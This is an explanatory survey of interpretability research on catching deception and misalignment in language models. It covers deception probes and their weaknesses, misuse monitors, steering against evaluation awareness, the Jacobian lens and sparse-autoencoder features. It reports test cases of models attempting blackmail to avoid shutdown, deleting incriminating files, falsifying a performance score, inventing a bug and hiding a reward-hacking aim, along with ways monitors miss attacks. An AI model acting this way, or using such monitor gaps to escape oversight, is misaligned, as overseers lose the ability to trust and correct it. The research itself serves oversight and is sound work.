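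### Strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research studied more varied deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Strategic deception means trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something. The team trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, using true statements of fact that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. They left out the last few tokens of each statement, presumably because a model that has finished a true statement is no longer about to lie.

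The tests were quite different from this training data. In one, the model played a trading bot that received an insider tip. If it traded on the tip, its boss asked whether it had inside information. Others used role-play in which a character had a reason to deceive. Each response was scored by averaging the probe's scores over its tokens. The researchers reported that, with the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on ordinary chats, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses.

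A replication, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), found that the released code set the threshold incorrectly, using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary chats instead of each response's average score. With the correct threshold, detection on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, and would have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noted that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly change how many lies the probe caught.

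A rate of 73% would still be useful if it held for other lies and other models, but Cooney and colleagues cite work in which probes of this type performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Probes that track something other than deception

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, which may not be deception. *Rift* (2026) trained one on lies about geography, and it perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The lies in all three subjects used the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned to detect the template rather than a general representation of lying.

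von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for this kind of error. They collected 8,916 responses from three models that either answered normally or played one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed an ordinary one, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt.

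They also built tests in which truth conflicts with some other property. In one, the model must give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the formatting instruction, and the wrong one as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that tracks truth should still rank 13 higher. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. The probe from Cooney and colleagues reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to the question "did you lie?"

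| Probe | True and false answers follow different prompts | Both follow the same character prompt | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, honesty instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues, "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Cooney and colleagues, "did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
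| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Scores far below 0.5 in the last column mean that a probe was mostly tracking obedience. This can happen because honest models usually follow instructions, so truth and obedience go together in most training data. The two-text probe that had worked well on sleeper agents scored close to chance even in the easiest condition.

The last row addresses the objection. Von Klinski and colleagues added training examples in which the system prompt tells the model to answer wrongly, and labelled them by whether the answer was true. A probe cannot fit these examples by tracking obedience. The improvement carried over to the character test, which was not part of the training, so better data can remove a known correlate. Unknown correlates are harder to remove. On Google's Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all the tests for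 specific correlates but only 0.17 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Some other factor must have caused the errors, and the researchers don't know what it is.

### The lack of genuine examples

Von Klinski and colleagues count a character's false statement as a lie if the model's default assistant persona would disagree with it. But an actor who plays a liar is not trying to deceive the audience. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives this as one of several reasons to doubt the labels that researchers use to test probes. Smith and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that nobody has a set of examples known to be strategic deception.

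One case that Smith and colleagues discuss comes from a benchmark in which the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the lie but also narrated its own posture and facial expression, as if writing fiction. In another case, a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model. It kept claiming this under questioning, so the prompt may have changed what it believed, in which case it wasn't lying. A model may also say something false as a trained reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden but has no idea what its owner will conclude.

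Researchers can label examples as deceptive when the model's chain of thought includes a stated intention to deceive. But a probe tested only on such cases may fail on deception that the model doesn't write down, which is where a probe would be most useful. Researchers can also train a probe on simple lies and hope that it generalises. Smith and colleagues accept that this may work, but point out that nobody could show that it had worked.

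Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training 13 model organisms and checking their beliefs indirectly. One of them believes that its user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When it translates a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine forms, so the belief affects its behaviour outside the lie. The probes were compared by balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of lies and honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so chance is 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's median fell from 0.85 on lies that a prompt requested to 0.52 on the trained organisms, and the "did you lie?" probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

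The two probes failed for different reasons. When the researchers prompted a model to keep the secret about gender, instead of training it to, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still did little better than chance, so it had trouble with this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training had changed the representation it relied on. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

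These results suggest that a single probe is unlikely to detect every kind of lie, at least with current methods. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompts used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. The best single probe improved on the baseline AUROC by 0.032, whereas picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit, since the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results. To choose a probe this way in practice, a tester would have to know what kind of deception to expect.

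### Probes as monitors in production

Researchers have made more progress using probes to detect misuse, where labels are much easier to get. An expert can usually decide whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack without knowing what the model believes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the misuse probes Google now runs on Gemini. Probes are appealing because they use activations the model has already computed, which makes them more than 10,000 times cheaper than asking a second language model to read each request.

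A basic linear probe missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts because it averaged its score over all the tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 100-token attack makes up only one part in 9,000 of that average. A revised probe averaged the scores over windows of ten tokens and took the highest average. With this and other changes, it missed 3% of such attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.2% on long harmless prompts. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to look innocent.

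Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. They also tried a combination in which the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model handles the rest, about 8% of requests. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the difference was small compared with the uncertainty.

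Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a monitor for Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI. The monitor is a small recurrent network, not a linear probe. It updates a memory at each token, so its score reflects both the current token and the conversation so far. They trained it on more than a million passages, with labels marking where in a conversation the harm occurred. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of difficult but harmless conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. When the researchers replayed earlier attacks on Beam, the monitor reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if it was flagged by the end of the response. The attackers could not adapt to the monitor in that replay.

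### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness

Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use, but this matters less for detecting deception than for explaining it. Smith and colleagues note that a detector could rely on a by-product of lying if that by-product always accompanied the lie.

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic used steering to study whether the model's good behaviour depended on evaluation awareness, its recognition that it was being tested. The tests included 100 artificial scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model misbehaved in none of them, but said in over 80% that it was being tested.

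*Tim Hua's Shortform* explains that they used two kinds of vector. Some were features from sparse autoencoders, and others were differences between the activations for contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a real conversation. Steering against these vectors made the model mention testing less often. With some vectors, it also began to misbehave, in up to 8 to 9% of scenarios, but with most the rate was between 1 and 5% or stayed at zero. Ten random features of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect was not just a result of disturbing the model.

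In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and never mentioned a test, while the steered model deleted them. This suggests that the refusal was influenced by an awareness of being tested that the model had not written down. Editing the chain of thought, as in the o3 study, could not have revealed this influence. However, the steered model also skipped its usual reasoning about whether to delete the files, so steering may simply have made it think less carefully. The vectors might also have partly represented ethical behaviour, although the contrasting prompts did not refer to good or bad conduct.

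Other results suggest that evaluation awareness explains only part of the good behaviour. In tests of financial crime, steering never caused misbehaviour. In tests of research sabotage, it raised the rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering. Anthropic also found that the awareness features only weakly predicted which of 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 would be misaligned. The steering experiment shows that these representations can affect behaviour, but they account for little of its variation without steering.

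In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) sees the experiment as a success for very simple methods. His team found that linear probes and steering vectors beat sparse autoencoders when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Sparse autoencoders did better at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of.

### What a silent probe can establish

Probes for misuse are mature enough to run in commercial products, with measured error rates and known weaknesses, but deception probes are still research tools. Cooney and colleagues think deception probes could become one useful tool among several in an audit, but that researchers are far from being able to make high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

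The difference matters most when a probe finds nothing. Suppose an investigator asks a model whether it has a hidden goal, the model answers no, and the investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that this is a lie. If a probe catches 73% of lies with a 1% false positive rate, a negative result lowers that chance to about 3%. The result on trained organisms was much worse. A balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the probe caught only about 5% of lies if the false positive rate stayed at 1%, and a negative result would lower the chance from 10% to 9.6%.

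Without labelled examples of the lies this model might tell, the investigator cannot know which calculation applies. There may also be no signal common to all deception, since Smith and colleagues expect its simpler forms to depend on separate mechanisms. A probe that detects one form could then miss another.

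## Reading a model's unspoken concepts with the Jacobian lens

A linear probe can find only a property that a researcher has chosen and labelled in advance. An open-ended readout translates an activation into words, so it can reveal concepts that nobody was looking for.

In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to search for recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored these results and reported progress it had invented. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a method they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate the model's activations into words. While the model was reading the results, these words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud". It had apparently taken the results for a prompt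 injection, an attack hidden in text that a model reads. An auditor who had not thought of this explanation could not have trained a probe for it.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A transformer's last steps are to normalise the residual stream and multiply it by W_U, the matrix that produces the logits. An older method, the logit lens, applies these final steps to the residual stream h_l at an earlier layer l and skips the layers in between:

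logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

The logit lens produces a ranked list of tokens. It works fairly well in late layers, because the residual stream is a running sum and little remains to be added. But a model may use different directions for the same concept in different layers, and the unembedding matrix W_U fits only the last layer. Gurnee and colleagues tried the logit lens on a question that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out "Mars" before answering "red". Before about 58% of the model's depth, the lens gave only fragments such as "vah" and "valea", and "Mars" appeared in later layers.

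The tuned lens is meant to correct for this. It uses a linear map at each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. Because the map learns to use anything that correlates with that output, it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On the same question, it gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards.

The J-lens relies on causes instead of correlations. Suppose that a researcher adds a very small vector δ to the residual stream at layer l and token position t, then lets the remaining layers run. The final residual stream at position t′ shifts by approximately

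change in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t) δ

The term in brackets is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number at the end for each unit of change in the j-th number at layer l. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over many prompts, over the positions t in each prompt, and over the current and all later positions t′:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

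Multiplying an activation by J_l converts it into the terms of the final layer, where W_U can read it:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging separates what a direction stands for from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. For example, suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in each of 100 prompts. In the five prompts that ask about legs, it also raises the score of "eight" by 10. Averaged over those five prompts alone, "eight" would rank first. Over all 100, the average effect is 1 for "spider" and 0.5 for "eight", so "spider" ranks first.

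Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. The J-lens already beat the other two lenses with ten sequences and improved only modestly after that, so fitting one takes fairly little compute. Neel Nanda's team fitted one to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four sequences. Nanda describes this in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

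Nanda also explains why it helps to include later positions. When a model processes the name "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts about him, such as his connection to basketball, before it is clear which ones it will need. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word, but it may well come up later. A lens that counts only effects on the next word could miss it.

### The J-space

Each row of W_U J_l is a direction at layer l that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call these directions J-lens vectors. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough J-lens vectors can match any activation, and finding such a sum is uninformative. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights.

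To find an activation's J-space part, they search for the closest combination of this kind. In Sonnet 4.5, this part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations. The readouts make sense only between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Earlier ones are mostly noise, and later ones simply match the next token.

### Swapping concepts during silent reasoning

To test whether the model uses a concept that appears in a readout, the researchers swapped it for another. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" vectors the activations contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6 instead of 8.

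Across 50 prompts with one unstated step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Replacing the intermediate concept ("spider" with "ant") took effect earlier than replacing the answer ("8" with "6"), by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the first swap doesn't change the answer directly through some of "8" already contained in the "spider" vector, since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

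Nanda finds this convincing for Claude, but his replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open-weight model, gave less clear results. Swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediate steps. He suspects this happened because his questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. He also failed to replicate the results on arithmetic and on planning rhymes, possibly because of mistakes or because the model was weaker. The basic pattern appeared in other tests, including questions in several languages.

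A separate method supports the arithmetic result in Claude. On "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in that order at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. The researchers then estimated a direction for each number without the lens, by averaging activations over many sums, and used these directions to replace one number with another. Replacing 21 changed the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth, and replacing 42 only at around 79%. The J-lens had first ranked the two numbers highly at these same depths.

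A model can also use one concept to answer different kinds of questions. The same swap of "France" for "China" changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Swaps between countries produced the correct new answer in 42 of 48 trials, but swaps between number words never did at normal strength. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them with directions that the J-lens does not capture.

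### Report and deliberate control

Gurnee and colleagues also asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the J-lens listed "Soccer". When they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

The researchers also tested whether a direction outside the J-space would work equally well. They measured each concept's direction without the J-lens, for instance by averaging the model's activations after asking it to talk about the concept. They then split this direction into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. They did the same for unstated reasoning steps. For the last row of the table, they also held the relevant J-space activity at its normal values so that the remainder could not act through it.

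| Part swapped | Report: new item among the model's top five answers | Reasoning: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the measured direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space activity held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6 to 7% of the direction's variance in the report test and 10 to 15% in the reasoning test, yet it produced most of the effect. This is good evidence that it plays a causal role in these tasks.

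The evidence for deliberate control is weaker. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the J-space. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. But for concepts and sums like these, mentioning the target in the prompt worked almost as well as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model that the target was irrelevant reduced its presence in the J-space, but telling it not to think about the target had little effect.

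### Performance with the J-space suppressed

Much of what a language model does needs no J-space activity. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Sonnet 4.5's J-space as it processed questions about a Spanish passage, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say, so that the ablation would disrupt its reasoning and not just its output. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated step to nearly zero, and made the model's summaries, translations and sonnets worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice tests,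 sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage was almost unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, from neuroscience. The theory holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that, in some parts of the network, J-space patterns have about a hundred times as many components reading from and writing to them as ordinary patterns do.

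Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the finding a landmark, but they point out that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that a brain uses to sustain a thought. Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness accept that some of the model's representations are unusually accessible, but they want more evidence that these form a single system. The J-lens selects directions for their effect on future words, so it should find influential ones even if each works through a different mechanism. Nanda is also persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate steps, but he takes no strong view on the analogy with the brain. Uses of the J-lens in safety research depend only on the claim about working memory.

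### Audits of Claude models

The most detailed audit used a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, the J-lens listed "leverage" and the first part of "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. The lens also listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which suggests that the model had recognised the scenario as artificial.

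The researchers then ablated the J-lens vectors for about 30 word forms related to testing, such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the ablation.

| | Normal | Testing words ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

This fits the earlier experiment in which steering Sonnet 4.5 away from evaluation awareness made it misbehave in some scenarios. In most runs with the ablation, the model still refused to blackmail, usually because it considered blackmail wrong. Evaluation awareness therefore explains at most part of its good behaviour.

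Nanda doubts that the ablation removed only an internal belief. It may have stopped the model from writing words such as "fake", and a model that never writes that it is being tested may reason differently from then on. However, the model did not mention a test in about 52 of the normal runs, and it attempted blackmail in none of them. If not mentioning a test were enough to raise the blackmail rate to 7%, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs would be only about 2%. This calculation treats the runs as independent and otherwise alike, so it makes Nanda's explanation less likely without ruling it out. Removing the same number of unrelated words would be a useful control.

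In the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the J-lens gave hints of misconduct as it happened. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that contained the score, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. In another case, the model failed to find a bug, and the lens showed "panic" at the point where the model decided to invent one.

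### Models trained to be misaligned

In those audits, the researchers could only infer what the model was doing, so they also applied the J-lens to two model organisms with known flaws. MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained the first on documents about ways to cheat at coding tasks, and then with reinforcement learning on such tasks, until it cheated often and misbehaved in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues gave it 40 ordinary coding requests, forced each response to begin with "I", and applied the lens to the activations at that word. "Fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" ranked highly, whereas a normal version of the model showed essentially none of these words. The signal was already present after training on the documents, grew with reinforcement learning, and weakened but persisted after safety training. It did not appear on requests unrelated to code.

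The other model, from Marks and colleagues, had learned to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score AI responses, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to hide this aim. The Jacobian lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's responses, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" It never showed these words in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word in the misaligned model.

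Nanda is impressed by the result on the hidden aim, because human auditors needed considerable effort to uncover it. He is less impressed by the coding result, since he suspects that any method can easily detect such broad misalignment. He also warns that narrow training can make a model represent its training topic constantly. A flaw that arose by accident during ordinary training might be represented much more weakly.

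The researchers also used the connection between speech and silent reasoning to change a model's behaviour. They interrupted unfinished tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained Haiku 4.5 to answer with ethical reflections. They then tested it without interruptions on transcripts in which an AI agent had invented a bug. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ablating the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection brought the score back up to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those vectors.

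### What the J-lens misses

The J-lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Blackmail" therefore appears as "black", and a concept with no short name may not appear. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's team found that one, meaning "what does it mean", appeared after ambiguous sentences. Steering the model away from this and three similar phrases made it more likely to miss puns, though the result is preliminary.

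Gurnee and colleagues partly solve the problem with a "template lens". They collect passages that lead up to a chosen word, average the model's activations at the end of each passage, and compare that average with the averages for other words. This gives a direction for the whole word "blackmail". But somebody has to list the words in advance, and the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

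A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate to each other. "Fake" appeared when Sonnet 4.5 recognised an artificial scenario, when Opus 4.5 received false search results, and when Opus 4.6 invented a bug. Only the context shows that the model had detected a deception in the first two cases and was committing one in the third, so an automatic monitor that flagged the word "fake" would treat all three alike.

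Other researchers have improved the readouts in early layers. *Circuits Updates*, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), introduces the J++ lens. The ordinary J-lens weights every token position equally, although some positions contribute very noisy derivatives. The J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how to weight the clusters, mostly by discarding the bad ones. It also filters out irrelevant tokens and computes the derivatives with a less error-prone method from *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor. The J++ lens still has one matrix per layer and produces single tokens, so it does not help with concepts that take more than one token.

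The method may also work poorly on small models. *J-lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2, a model from 2019. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. The J-lens is not meant for predicting the answer, and it does this worse than the logit lens in Claude too. But on GPT-2 it also did worse than the logit lens on a task that should have suited it. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how large a model must be to develop a J-space.

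Most of a model's activity lies outside the J-space, which is the most important limit for safety. Sonnet 4.5 can track the length of a line of text and break it at the right place without any number appearing in the J-lens unless someone asks about it. A model that had practised a harmful behaviour often enough might carry it out in the same automatic way. Gurnee and colleagues therefore do not claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient, and a readout that shows nothing harmful is weak evidence that a model has no harmful plan.

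### Descriptions in sentences

Two other methods describe activations in full sentences, which can express relations that a list of words cannot. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers insert an activation into the oracle's input, where the vector for a word would normally go, and add a question such as "Does the model believe it is being tested?" They train the oracle on examples with known answers, then use it on new activations and questions.

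A natural-language autoencoder needs no such answers. It consists of two models that researchers train together. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into a text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the difference between the two:

error = ‖*h* − reconstructor(verbaliser(*h*))‖²

If the reconstruction is accurate, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

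Both methods can produce descriptions that are fluent but false. An oracle can give an answer that is plausible in the situation but that the activation does not support. An autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the description is true. If the verbaliser writes "the user is a doctor" whenever a text is formal, the reconstructor can learn to treat this sentence as a sign of formal language. The reconstruction error then falls, but the sentence misleads a human reader whenever the user is not a doctor.

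Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce this risk in their "oracle lens", which also produces phrases. They first trained its reconstructor to turn phrases into template-lens directions, then froze it so that it could not adapt to false descriptions. In the blackmail test, the oracle lens produced phrases such as "blackmail him by revealing" and "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". The oracle lens accounts for only 31% of the variance in activations, after rescaling, and reconstructs them much less accurately than a natural-language autoencoder.

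Comparing methods is another way to check a description. The researchers used the J-lens to compute an evaluation-awareness score, the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus that of 100 unrelated words. They tested it on 198 moments in audits of Opus 4.6 at which an autoencoder's description indicated unspoken awareness of a test, and on 594 other moments. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.853. Nanda takes this as some support for both methods, but notes that both rely on how the model represents its vocabulary, so they may share some errors.

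In other cases, the methods disagree. A user wrote to Opus 4.6 in English about drinking vodka alone at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. The autoencoder's output suggested that the model represented the user as Russian even before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed nothing related to Russia at that point. This was one of two cases out of six in which an automated auditor did clearly worse with the J-lens than with the autoencoder. The autoencoder may have produced a false detail, or the J-lens may have missed a real one. Researchers could test this by steering the model away from the supposed representation before it reads "vodka" and checking whether it still replies in Russian.

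## Features found by sparse autoencoders in Claude 3 Sonnet

The Jacobian lens finds only concepts that have their own token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit because it learns a dictionary of features from the model's activations, and researchers then work out what each feature stands for. In May 2024, Anthropic published results from SAEs with up to 34 million features, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model it had released two months earlier. Until then, researchers had tried the method mainly on much smaller models.

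### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons in a network appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. This makes them hard to use as units for explaining the network, though some researchers now think the problem is smaller than it looked. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap a little.

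Suppose that an activation has only two numbers, and that a model represents three concepts at equal angles:

dogs = (1, 0), taxes = (−0.5, 0.87), rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

All three concepts affect the first number, so a researcher who studied that number alone would find it polysemantic. The directions still separate the concepts. A text about dogs produces the activation (1, 0), whose dot product is 1 with the dogs direction and −0.5 with each of the others. If the researcher ignores negative dot products, only the dogs direction remains.

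A text about both dogs and taxes produces (0.5, 0.87), and those two concepts each score only 0.5. If all three concepts are present, their directions cancel out to (0, 0), the same result as when none are present. Superposition therefore works only when few of the concepts occur together. It also works better with more dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so the space can hold far more than 4,096 directions that barely interfere with each other.

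### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has to find these directions without knowing the concepts. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

Here e_i is a learned direction, b_i is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the active features, each with its own direction d_i, and a constant vector c:

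reconstruction = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

loss = ‖x − reconstruction‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, which grows when the features fail to capture part of the activation. The second term penalises the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how heavily. Without the penalty, training would not favour simple descriptions. In the example above, (1, 0) equals 1 × dogs, but it also equals 1.5 × dogs + 0.5 × taxes + 0.5 × rain. The penalty is λ for the first sum and 2.5λ for the second. The second term includes the length ‖d_i‖ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving a feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction.

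The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of every active feature, a problem called shrinkage. If only dogs is present, with strength 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. A newer design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the K strongest features for each activation.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the residual stream at Sonnet's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

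| Features in the dictionary | Share never active in 10 million tokens | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

The last column shows feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into several narrower ones. What counts as a single feature therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researchers choose.

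Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, or by having a language model read them and write a description. One feature in the largest dictionary appeared to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations on how well they fitted this label. The strong activations fitted well, while weaker ones also occurred on related landmarks. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. When the researchers clamped the feature, fixing it at ten times its highest observed value, Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

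The ratings measure specificity (whether the concept is present when the feature is active) but not sensitivity (whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present). The researchers found sensitivity much harder to test. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. Sensitivity is especially important for a safety monitor, because a monitor that relied on a deception feature would miss any lie during which the feature was inactive.

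Labels also need testing against alternatives. Another feature was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It also responded to division by zero and to similar bugs in other programming languages, but not to the same typo in an English sentence, so "errors in code" fits better than "typos". Clamping the feature to a high value made Sonnet report an error in correct code, and clamping it to a negative value made Sonnet ignore a real one.

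A feature can be very active without affecting the answer. When Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, ablating the features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers had some of the largest effects, though these features ranked only 97th and 70th by activity. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

### Features related to deception

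The dictionaries also contained features for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns and biding one's time. When the secrecy feature was clamped to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet's written reasoning included a plan to lie to the user. Activating a feature for scam emails made Sonnet write one, which it normally refused to do.

In a subtler case, Sonnet was asked to forget a word. It replied that it had, which is impossible for a transformer while the word is still in the text it is processing. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this reply. Clamping the feature to twice its maximum made Sonnet reveal the word and explain that it could not forget it. A ready-made dictionary is useful here because the researchers might not have thought to build a probe for internal conflict.

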